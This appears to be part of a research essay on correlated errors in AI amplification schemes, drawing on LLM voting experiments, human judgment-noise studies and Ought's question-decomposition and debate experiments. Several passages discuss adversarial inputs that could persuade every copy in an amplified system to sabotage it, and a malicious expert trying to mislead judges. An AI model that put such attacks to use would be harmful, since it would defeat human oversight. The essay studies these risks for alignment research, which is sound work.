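### A million small votes

The closest large experiment used AI models in place of people. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks into its 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to fresh calls of the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

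1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, such a vote fails about once in a billion moves. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

The errors were not independent, though. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers counted many more such moves when they allowed very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers, which they took as signs of confusion, removed some of the shared errors. A few moves still had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The copies had no memory of earlier moves, so carry-over from those moves cannot explain the pattern.

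In an earlier check, the model was run twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and got none wrong both times. This is only weak evidence against correlated errors, because at an error rate of one in a thousand, even ρ = 0.1 would produce only about one such double error. The full puzzle is a far more sensitive test, since a correlation of just 0.01 would add about ten double errors to the one expected by chance. Anyone measuring ρ among careful annotators would face the same difficulty, because they would need many repeated questions to find any shared mistakes.

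Voting succeeded here because the right move led the vote on every step, including the difficult ones. The researchers could also recognise many suspect answers by their length or format. Hugh's low estimates of cost would pass both the vote and a check of length or format. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, develop a theory of agents that check one another's partial results, in which an agent may abstain but never vouches for something false. They explicitly exclude confident mistakes and correlated failures, so their theory doesn't cover Hugh's estimates, which are both.

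### Sharing a plan so that others can take over

Voting is harder to use when an agent makes a series of decisions. Three benign agents may each form a good plan but propose different first actions. Choosing one action commits the group to the plan of the agent that proposed it. If that agent later goes wrong, the other two cannot continue because they don't know its plan.

Christiano therefore required more than agreement on each action. If one agent could build up private state, such as a plan and the reasons for it, the agents must be able to develop a shared version that serves the same purpose, so that any of them can carry on if another fails. He added that it would be enough for pairs of agents to do this, provided the third could arbitrate if something went wrong later.

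A shared state can spread errors as well as plans. Suppose Hugh, Ines and Omar plan the cost branch together, and Hugh suggests starting from the planners' forecasts and adding a tenth. If the others agree, all three will produce low estimates, and replacing Hugh halfway through won't correct them. Let δ be the probability that the shared plan contains a mistake that sound agents would follow. The group then fails with probability at least δ, however well it votes afterwards. To match the 0.03 per cent failure rate calculated for independent voting at ε = 1 per cent, δ must be no higher than 0.03 per cent.

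But planning together lets Ines and Omar object before anyone acts, which they can't do while the plan is in Hugh's head. Whether this helps depends on how closely they examine the plan. If the group adopts one member's plan without examining it, δ is still 1 per cent, and the later votes will be unanimous whether the plan is right or wrong. If two sound members can always spot a faulty plan, δ falls to 0.03 per cent. It would probably help if each person wrote down a plan before the discussion, so that anyone who later disagrees can compare the agreed plan with their own.

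This is much easier when the state is simple, as in the Hanoi system. Each call returned its move and the new position of the disks, and the next call started from the position that had won the vote. The calls didn't need to pass on anything else, because Meyerson and colleagues had written the same strategy into every prompt. A flaw in that strategy would have affected all million moves, and voting could not have removed it.

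### Questions that most draws get wrong

One reader of Christiano's proposal asked whether it relied on independent results, since combining three identical agents would not help. Christiano said yes, and pointed to his definition, under which a benign policy must be benign on all inputs. Another reader objected that the scheme does harm on questions where the agent is very likely to fail. The worked example's formula supports this objection, because a majority vote of three fails more often than a single draw whenever a draw fails more than half the time. If draws fail 60 per cent of the time on a question, votes fail about 65 per cent of the time, and if draws fail 80 per cent of the time, votes fail about 90 per cent of the time.

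The second reader recognised that Christiano had assigned such questions to a separate problem, security amplification, but still wondered why a failure would ever be independent of the input. Christiano later used himself as an example to explain the distinction. If he had a destructive urge one day in a million, a large group of his copies could outvote the one affected. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

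Security amplification aims to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano proposed splitting each input until nobody in the group has to look at anything complicated enough to contain an attack. He measured a question's complexity by how unlikely a person generating questions at random would be to produce it. If every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one person, any attack on the group must be more complex than that. The simple questions also have to be safe, which people could test directly. Ten people each generating a question every 30 seconds would get through about two million in a working year, and Christiano believed that a more deliberate search could cover the equivalent of 100 million. He was fairly comfortable assuming that this many questions would contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none.

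Christiano originally hoped to do the splitting through meta-execution, in which agents work with references to parts of an input instead of reading all of it. He later added that this could not work on its own. One critic argued that an attacker could still target the whole system, even if each agent saw only harmless fragments, because meta-execution can apparently carry out any computation.

An ordinary misconception such as Hugh's fits neither problem well. It depends on the question, which violates the premise of the vote. Yet the question that triggers it is common and simple (what did a comparable project cost?), and splitting a task produces more such questions. Christiano thought that probably nothing could be done if an agent failed whenever it met a phrase as common as "one more". He accepted that a sufficiently capable system might discover its own weakness and correct for it,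 as a large tree might by asking whether planners' forecasts are usually right. But he did not count this as security amplification, because a weak system needs protection before it can make such discoveries.

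## What one person carries from one question to the next

The worked example assumed that Hugh's errors in different estimates have a correlation of 0.1, and that he has a 90 per cent chance of missing his own mistake when he checks his work. The measurements relevant to these figures come from guessing contests, courts, baseball and data labelling rather than from amplification.

### Asking the same person again

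In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked participants eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each question, immediately for one group of 255 people and three weeks later for another group of 173. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues give the average squared errors from the original data, in squared percentage points.

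| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of the two averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| After three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The average beat either guess alone because part of each error is random and partly cancels. The size of the gain reveals the correlation. If M₁ and M₂ are the squared errors of the two guesses and C is the average product of the two errors, the averaged guess has a squared error of

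(M₁ + M₂ + 2C)/4.

Solving for C and dividing by √(M₁M₂) gives a correlation of 0.70 for immediate guesses and 0.55 for guesses three weeks apart. Both figures include errors that most people make on a given question, so they overstate how much of the correlation is specific to the person. The instruction to give a different guess probably lowers both figures.

Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Leuven, and averaging helped again, both immediately and after three weeks. A much larger test came from Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, its visitors could compete for €100,000 by guessing the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all the guesses, nearly 1.2 million in total. About 60,000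 people a year guessed more than once. Some guesses were far too high, so they used the logarithm of the ratio of each guess to the true number. On this scale, a first guess was typically off by a factor of around six.

They split each error into a part common to all players, a part peculiar to the player, and a part that changes from guess to guess. Let τ² be the variance of the player's own part and ω² the variance of the changing part. An endless series of guesses by one player averages away only the changing part and leaves τ². Averaging one guess each from T different players leaves (τ² + ω²)/T. The two are equally good when

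T = 1 + ω²/τ².

After removing the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem put T between 1.46 and 1.57 for people who guessed at least five times. Unlimited guesses from one person are therefore worth about as much as single guesses from one and a half people. The correlation between two guesses by the same person, τ²/(τ² + ω²), is simply 1/T, or 0.64 to 0.68. (This is the worked example's limit of K/ρ effective judgments, with K = 1.)

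The correlation weakens with time. It was above 0.8 for guesses that a player entered together and about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart. The temporary part of the correlation halved roughly every eight days. A second guess made immediately raises the number of effective judgments from 1 to 1.11, and one made weeks later raises it to 1.33. Players chose when to guess again and could talk to one another in between, so waiting may not be the whole cause. Van Dolder and van den Assem also point out that the Leuven replication found no extra benefit from the delay.

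The players also shared a large error. In 2015 the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was still 86 per cent too high.

Hugh gets 10 per cent of his yes-or-no answers wrong. If we assume, as a rough guide, that a correlation of 0.65 also applies to these answers, the probability that he repeats a wrong answer on a second look is 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.9, or 68.5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure for guesses made together, it would be 82 per cent. A person who can see his earlier answer may well repeat it more often than one who starts afresh, so the 90 per cent in the worked example looks high but plausible.

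### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The casino players kept answering one question, whereas most of Hugh's answers are to different questions. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, have a vocabulary that helps to connect the two cases. Noise is their word for variation between judgments that ought to be identical. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They trace such differences to three sources:

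- Level noise: one judge is harsher on average than another.
- Pattern noise: judges differ over which cases deserve more, so that a generally tough judge may be lenient about certain offences.
- Occasion noise: the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day.

Level noise and pattern noise together make up stable error, apart from any error that the whole pool shares. Hugh's trust in forecasts is pattern noise because it affects only some questions. Occasion noise includes carry-over and one-off slips. It also includes influences unrelated to earlier questions, such as a bad night's sleep, which can push a whole day's answers in the same direction.

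Let L, P and O be the variances of the three kinds of noise. If occasion noise is independent from one answer to the next, the correlations between two of Hugh's errors are

same question, asked twice: (L + P)/(L + P + O)

two unrelated questions: L/(L + P + O).

The casino contests measure the upper expression but not how it divides between L and P. Suppose level noise made up 10 per cent of the variance, pattern noise 55 per cent and occasion noise 35 per cent. Hugh's errors would then have a correlation of 0.65 when he repeats a question, but only 0.1 when he moves to an unrelated one.

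Level noise varies widely between occupations. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, mention that two judges in New York's immigration court granted asylum in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, while three others granted it in over 80 per cent during the same four years. The court assigns cases to judges at random. With rates of exactly 10 and 80 per cent, two decisions by the same judge would have a correlation of about 0.47 within this group of five. These judges are the court's extremes, so the figure for all its judges would be lower.

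Baseball umpires are at the low end. An umpire is supposed to call a pitch a strike if it crosses an officially defined zone and a ball if it doesn't, and a tracking system later reveals the mistakes. Umpires call strikes on about 30 per cent of these pitches, and the standard deviation of this rate between umpires is only one percentage point. This gives a correlation of 0.01²/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.0005. A precise rule and a way of checking people against it seem to leave very little level noise, but few questions in a tree will have either.

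Labelling studies suggest that differences between annotators often depend on the item. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets in which people had rated the harmfulness of online comments. In the two analysed in full, no annotator trait, such as age or gender, predicted ratings by itself, but some traits did matter in combination with features of the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. The model gave each annotator a separate baseline, so people could still differ in overall severity, but their recorded traits did not explain any such differences.

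In a more direct comparison, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.31 between annotators and 1.50 between items for ratings about sensitive content. Real differences between the items may account for some of the spread between items, but the small spread between annotators suggests that they were similarly severe.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate an item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. They found evidence of all three in a dataset where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. To illustrate a stable tendency, they imagine an annotator who twice mislabels a claim about vitamin D for lack of medical knowledge. This error would show up only on medical questions, so in the terms of *Noise* it is pattern noise.

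*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found level and pattern noise among both laboratory annotators and online workers, even though the questions needed only common sense. Its figures for pattern noise can't give a value for P, because they measure how much disagreement varies from question to question and would be zero if every question were equally contentious.

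In the transit tree, Hugh's 20 tunnel estimates answer different questions, but those questions all trigger his trust in forecasts, so his pattern noise recurs in every estimate. The correlation between his errors could therefore be much closer to 0.65 than to 0.1. At 0.65, the branch's 60 estimates would be equivalent to 4.5 independent judgments, compared with 21 at 0.1.

### From one decision to the next

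Carry-over is harder to isolate than stable error, because a lenient judge will often grant two cases in a row without the first affecting the second. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled for how often each asylum judge and loan officer approved cases, and tested whether the previous decision still affected the next one. In all three occupations they studied, a yes made the next decision less likely to be a yes.

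| Decision-makers | Decisions | Change after a yes | Stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 150,357 by 357 judges | −0.5 points | −3.3 points for similar cases on the same day, among judges without extreme grant rates |
| Indian loan officers on flat pay | Sessions of six loan files | −8 points | −23 points among officers with moderate approval rates |
| Baseball umpires | About 1.5 million pitches, 127 umpires | −0.9 points | −1.5 points when the umpire had also called the pitch immediately before |

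A yes means granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike. The changes are in percentage points, and dividing them by 100 gives roughly the correlations between neighbouring decisions that remain after stable differences are removed.

For loans and pitches, the researchers could also compare each decision with the right answer, and the effect did cause mistakes. Among the moderate loan officers on flat pay, it reversed about 9 per cent of decisions. It was much weaker among officers who earned more for accuracy. In baseball, the effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones, so the most uncertain leaves of a tree would probably be the most affected.

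About 85 per cent of the loan sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the effect could also come from officers who noticed this pattern and correctly became more suspicious after approving several files. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely, because they would expect officers with more money at stake to use the pattern more, but those officers showed less of the effect.

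Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, the belief that a run of similar outcomes must soon end. The main alternative is a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weaker. For judges and loan officers, the previous decision mattered but the previous case's measured quality added nothing further, which fits the gambler's fallacy better. They could not rule out contrast, because their measures of quality were imperfect. In a tree, contrast could distort a cost estimate that follows a much larger one, while the gambler's fallacy would mainly affect series of yes-or-no judgments.

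In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for the same effects among online workers, whose job is closer to an annotator's. Workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two events came first. The more accurate workers were again less likely to choose a label if they had chosen it on the previous item. For a worker who would otherwise choose each label half the time, the estimates imply that choosing a label on one item lowers the chance of choosing it on the next from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent for sentences and 36 per cent for events.

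When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, however, a high score raised the next one, with a coefficient of 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for those whose work the researchers rejected as poor. Carry-over can therefore push neighbouring errors in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on the task. Among good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still getting used to the scale at first.

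The translation ratings also show how carry-over can link the errors of different people. All the workers on a batch saw its sentences in the same order. A translation that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, than one that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because the same preceding translation had influenced them all. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which makes the influences independent so that averaging can reduce them. In the transit tree, Hugh, Ines and Omar could lose some of the benefit of voting on the ground-stability question if they had all just read the same alarming report.

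Newer labelling studies find order effects too, though few isolate the cause. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck et al. (2024) find that annotators' judgments change with the order in which they see items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported scoring texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. This fits a contrast effect, but it is only one person's impression.

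*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled tweets. Their runs of identical labels grew longer from batch to batch, and the median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. The longer runs could mean that people had started to repeat their last label, or that later batches contained more tweets of one kind. The three took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on, so speed alone does not identify careless answers.

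Some influences last much longer than one item. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled examples and unknowingly received 80 of them twice. One gave the same label both times in 61 cases and the other in 67. The second annotator also marked 5.6 per cent of one group of examples as annoying in the first batch and 10 per cent in the second, which was labelled on a later day. There was no drift within either batch.

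A shift like this could undo one advantage of reusing people in a tree. In the worked example, each person's lean cancelled when the parent subtracted one design's overrun from the other's. If Omar estimated the tunnel's overruns on Monday and the surface line's on Tuesday, a lean that changed overnight would not fully cancel. He could avoid this by splitting each design's estimates across both days, so that both sets contain Monday's lean and Tuesday's.

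### From separate cases to parts of one problem

On these figures, carry-over between neighbours would matter little for the cost branch. If it adds a correlation of r between neighbouring errors, then with 20 estimates per person, the denominator of the effective number of judgments changes from 2.9 to about 2.9 + 1.9r. With the largest figure for asylum judges, r = −0.033, the denominator falls to 2.84 and the effective number is still about 21. Carry-over links only the 19 pairs of neighbouring estimates by the same person, whereas stable error links all 190 pairs.

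The gambler's fallacy could do more harm to the ten-step branch about the tunnel's opening date. If the argument is sound, all ten steps deserve a yes, and someone prone to the fallacy finds such a run suspicious. If each judgment depends only on the one before it, with the loan officers' correlation of −0.08, the chance that one judge passes all ten sound steps falls from 35 to 32 per cent. The true effect might be larger, because longer runs seem to provoke a stronger reaction. After two grants in a row, asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant the next case than after two denials.

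All these estimates come from settings that differ from a question tree. The casino asked a single question, so it resembles a tree only where the same person answers one question repeatedly. Everyone there saw the same glass, and people could differ only in eyesight, geometry and grasp of the task. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore expect a player's own bias to matter more in most other tasks. The forecasts in the transit tree leave more room for people to differ, so ρ for a repeated question could exceed 0.65.

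The asylum cases, loan files and translations resemble sibling leaves more closely because one person works through many items of the same kind, though each item was a separate matter. The leaves of a cost branch are more alike and often come one after another. Chen and colleagues found carry-over about three times as strong when two successive asylum seekers had the same nationality. But an annotator who writes a paragraph of reasons will usually spend longer on a leaf than an umpire on a pitch, and loan officers who spent more time on a file showed less carry-over.

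The more fundamental difference is that one asylum case contains no evidence about the next applicant, so it is a mistake to let one decision influence the next. Subquestions in a tree all concern a single problem, so the answer to one can be evidence about another. If Hugh has just learned from the construction branch that the tunnel runs through wet clay, he is right to expect higher maintenance costs. But the same knowledge may also show him what the top question is. He could then bias his answers towards the design he prefers, and errors in different branches would all favour the same conclusion. We can't tell from a correlation between neighbouring asylum decisions how strong this effect would be, or whether the benefit of what Hugh learns would outweigh it.

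An experiment could separate the two by giving some people subquestions in random order, giving others the same subquestions alongside the rest of the problem, and comparing both sets of answers with known solutions. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) uses a similar design for speech. Workers labelled the emotion in utterances presented either in random order or in context, and the researchers compared the labels with the speakers' own reports of what they felt.

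## Ought's experiments with people who each saw one piece of a problem

Between 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought ran experiments that split problems into trees of questions for people to answer. Each person worked on a small piece of a problem and usually did not see the rest. Ought wanted to find out whether people could solve hard problems this way, not to measure correlated errors. But it drew the people for every tree from a limited group, and it mattered who answered which piece.

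### Mosaic: reading questions in 90-second pieces

Mosaic was a web app in which a participant opened one workspace at a time, read the question in it, and either answered it or split it into subquestions. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions, held about once a week, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, in all but one session. Every session except the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

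A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought considered the sessions exploratory and thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

A scheduler stopped two people from working on the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure people resolved subquestions before their parents. Ought didn't list keeping people away from trees they had already worked on as one of the scheduler's jobs, and this could hardly have been done with so small a group. In the second session, the participants worked on five trees. If they spent half the hour on the questions and half on discussion, each person had time for about 20 turns, or about four per tree.

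A participant who had read three pieces of a passage already knew a good deal about it before opening the fourth. Ought had also dropped its early rules asking participants to hold back, so they could use what they remembered. They discussed strategy and problems in a chat during the session. If anyone mentioned there that an author was being ironic, the whole group would read the remaining pieces as ironic, whether or not the author was.

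Over several sessions the participants also built up a shared document of strategies. Ought concluded that norms matter a lot, for example on whether to use up a subtree's time budget or return unused time. Norms about evidence could bias answers, though norms about time need not. If everyone trusted the first sentence of a paragraph to state its point, they would all make the same mistake on a passage where it didn't. In the notation H(q, w, s), memory carries one person's state s from piece to piece, a chat gives several people part of the same state, and norms make the people w more alike.

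The variance formula for the cost branch gives a rough idea of how much this can reduce the number of independent judgments. Suppose eight people split 60 estimates, with a correlation ρ of 0.1 between the errors in two estimates by the same person. If different people's errors are unrelated, the estimates are worth about 36 independent judgments. If a shared document or conversation raises the correlation γ between different people's errors to 0.05, they are worth about 14. With the same γ, even estimates from 60 people who gave one each would be worth only about 15 independent judgments.

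Ought made two further changes that affect independence. To save time, it introduced oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. They answered the subquestions from which Ought would learn least about whether splitting works. An oracle who answers several subquestions about a passage bases all the answers on one reading, so one misreading can cause errors in several parts of the tree. Ought also came to prefer limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace, over limiting their time, which made them frantic. Less hurry should reduce slips, but it probably reduces stable errors less, so these would make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

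### Relay: ten minutes each, mostly among strangers

Relay, a simpler app, did not use the tree. Participants took ten-minute turns on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and left their notes and code for the next person. Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work. Participants made at least five attempts on 25 problems and solved four.

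That is an average of fewer than three turns for each person who signed up. Ought found that people tended to need several attempts to get a feel for the task, because the group does best when each person makes a small contribution and leaves things in better order for the next. Many must have stopped before learning this. Participants' skill at the puzzles also varied widely, and some could not have solved them alone, so it is hard to tell which failures came from splitting up the work.

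Ought also reported that, among strangers, nobody could be confident that earlier participants' code was free of bugs, and sometimes it was not. In the worked example, fresh checkers were far better than Hugh at finding his mistakes. But a newcomer to Relay had ten minutes to understand the problem, the notes and the code, and add something. Suppose a newcomer with so little time misses 80 per cent of errors instead of 30. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong to begin with, 5.1 per cent would still be wrong after three newcomers had checked them, compared with 7.3 per cent after Hugh checked himself three times, so the lack of time would remove most of the benefit of using fresh checkers.

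Participants partly got around this by writing tests for the parts of a problem. Someone who doesn't understand the code can still run a test, but a test written by the code's author may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Ought switched to running Relay in teams, added a chat, and let people look up the problems they had worked on and follow their progress. These changes addressed the complaints about strangers and gave participants more ways to carry knowledge from one turn to another.

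### What practice has to achieve

Ought had concluded from its early internal trials that it wanted "a mostly persistent group of participants" who could become skilled at splitting questions and improve their strategies together. This is largely because each new person has to learn the job, so spreading a fixed number of tasks over more people means spending more time on beginners. A persistent group gives better answers, but its errors are less independent because each member answers more of the questions.

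The worked example's formula shows how much better the answers have to be. Suppose that K practised people share n estimates equally, each with a typical error of σ_p, while n newcomers give one estimate each, with a typical error of σ_n. Leaving aside errors that everyone shares, the practised group's average is more accurate if

σ_n²/σ_p² > 1 + ρ(n/K − 1).

The right-hand side is the interviewer design effect. For three people and 60 estimates at ρ = 0.1, it is 2.9, so the three practised people are the better choice only if the newcomers' typical error is at least 1.7 times as large as theirs. At ρ = 0.65, the value suggested by people's repeated guesses at the casino, it must be 3.7 times as large.

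A larger group with a little practice looks attractive by this measure. If 20 people give three estimates each, the design effect at ρ = 0.1 is only 1.2, and practice offsets this effect once it reduces the typical error by 9 per cent. But Relay's participants averaged about three turns each, which Ought said was too few to learn the job. The formula also assumes that people finish their tasks. Participants solved only four of 40 problems, so finishing was the more urgent concern, and Ought understandably put skill first.

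The theory also gives a reason to keep the same people in the group. In HCH, Hugh's copies understand one another's notes and know how the others would phrase a question. People who have worked together for months do this better than strangers, but they also share more misconceptions.

### Votes on each piece, and trees that never ended

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers to asking them to evaluate answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters. The answers came from two experts who could read the whole review, one honest and one trying to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six further questions, each of which went to a different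 judge, who also chose between two answers.

This kept the same person from answering both a parent question and its child, the kind of reuse that most harmed checking in the worked example. It did not by itself stop one person from judging two sibling questions.

The trees were still very large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments (nearly nine each, on average) on 42 subquestions, and after more than two months nobody had reached an answer to the top question. However evenly they shared the work, the same person must have done both assignments in at least 768 pairs, about 4 per cent of all the pairs in that tree. Over two months people would have forgotten many of the details, but their general beliefs and habits would have lasted.

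Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree. A single path has far fewer questions than the whole tree, so a project can more easily find a fresh judge for each.

Ought also planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote, which works well against accidental mistakes. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer, and Ought did not want the malicious expert to win because of such a mistake. By October 2019, the number of participants had grown to more than 60, and together they worked more than 150 hours a week.

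Ought gave up its hope that good strategies would emerge as many people played. It decided that a few people had to focus on designing strategies, and that its staff would do this and then test how well participants followed them. Shared instructions can make judges more consistent, but voting cannot remove a flaw in the instructions, just as it cannot remove a flaw in the single strategy behind the Hanoi moves.

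### Judging arguments one step at a time

The last experiment, which produced the most data, was published by William Saunders and colleagues at Ought in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether true or false, out of smaller claims and short quotes. A different expert added quotes to undermine each step. Judges saw a single step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence for it.

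Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the bare claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judged whether the subclaims supported the main claim, and others judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim. Depth 2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. At least four people judged each step.

Saunders and colleagues pooled the estimates for each step by taking a percentile. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, while a low percentile gives more weight to the doubters. They counted a step as valid if the pooled figure exceeded a threshold, then applied the weakest-link rule to the whole claim. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. More than half of the judgments (1,552) were at depth 2.

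| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59 per cent | 69 per cent | 23 per cent |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55 per cent | 65 per cent | 69 per cent |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, the number that the experts originally built.)

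The researchers chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, above 80 per cent. The table therefore shows the accuracy of a rule fitted to these trees, and accuracy would probably be lower on new ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right for 25 of the 49 trees, compared with 34 for the fitted rule at depth 2.

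The evidence helped. Without it, judges gave true and false claims the same median probability, 50 per cent, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. But Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

### How the pooling rule changed the result

The results at depth 2 depended heavily on the pooling rule. The first row below is the fitted rule again, and the counts in the other rows follow from the precision and recall that Saunders and colleagues report for three other settings. (Recall is the share of true claims accepted.)

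| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23 per cent | 10 | 1 | 69 per cent |
| 1st | 29 per cent | 9 | 1 | 67 per cent |
| 25th | 50 per cent | 12 | 8 | 59 per cent |
| 50th | 75 per cent | 6 | 4 | 55 per cent |

With seven or eight judgments per step, the first percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment, so the most accurate rule in the table gave every judge nearly a veto. A tree at depth 2 received about 32 judgments, and one judgment well below 23 per cent was normally enough to reject the claim. A majority vote, by contrast, overrules a lone dissenter.

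A veto also makes the outcome depend on how many people judge a step, and the researchers did not hold that number constant. If a judge wrongly vetoes a sound step 2 per cent of the time, an argument with 16 judgments survives 72 per cent of the time and one with 32 judgments only 52 per cent. Some true claims may have been rejected simply because more people judged them.

### Wide disagreement and a shared lean

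Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Saunders and colleagues had expected pooling judgments to smooth out occasional errors, and they suggest that so much variation means the task was not clear enough. Pooling judgments from more people can reduce this kind of variation.

The judges also leaned in the same direction, with average estimates above 50 per cent for most steps, even where the expert considered the claim false. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot average out this bias and may make the result worse. Suppose that estimates for a false step are roughly normally distributed across all possible judges, with a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 25 points. One judge rates the step below 50 per cent about one time in three. The average of seven judges falls below 50 per cent about one time in seven, and the average of 70 does so less than once in a thousand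 times.

On the same assumptions, at least one of seven judges gives an estimate below 23 per cent about 40 per cent of the time. For a sound step with an average estimate of 80 per cent and the same spread, this happens 8 per cent of the time. When most people lean towards believing a claim, the estimates of the few who doubt it can provide much of the useful information, which may be why a near-veto did best on these trees.

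Saunders and colleagues examined each mistake, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. They list nine false positives (false claims that the method accepted), although their precision and accuracy figures imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight involved steps that were too complex, and most of the nine had both problems.

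In one of their examples, slightly simplified, the claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described the film as being about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, but the signs of this were scattered through the review. If S is the claim, q the quotes and t the whole text, the researchers describe such cases as

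P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Any sensible judge who sees only q will accept the claim, just as an outdated geological map would mislead Hugh, Ines and Omar alike.

Another claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them established that the reviewer was glad because of the political statement, and the actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. An attentive judge could have noticed this gap, so here the judges did make a shared mistake. The opposing expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no quote in the review stated the flaw.

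To address such common causes, the researchers propose allowing rebuttals to contain claims and explanations, making individual steps simpler, and giving judges better instructions and more practice. They had not yet tried any of these. Saunders and colleagues do not compare different pools of judges, so it is unknown whether judges from a different background would have spotted more of the gaps.

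One expert's errors, such as a misreading of the review, could also spread through a tree before any judge saw it, because the same expert wrote the main claim and subclaims and chose the supporting quotes. The expert's opinion also served as the correct answer. Mistakes by these experts contributed substantially to eight of the 12 false negatives, the true claims that the method rejected. In five of the 12, the truth of the main claim was itself ambiguous, and in three of the nine false positives the main claim was not necessarily false. Some of the errors in the tables may therefore have been made by the experts rather than the judges.

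### Who judged which steps

Many participants judged several steps of the same tree. In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues attribute this to the limited pool of participants and call the risk "information contamination", meaning that a judge who has seen other steps may answer differently from one who has not. Where possible, they avoided assigning people to the same tree twice. They also asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded the judgments of those who said yes. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree.

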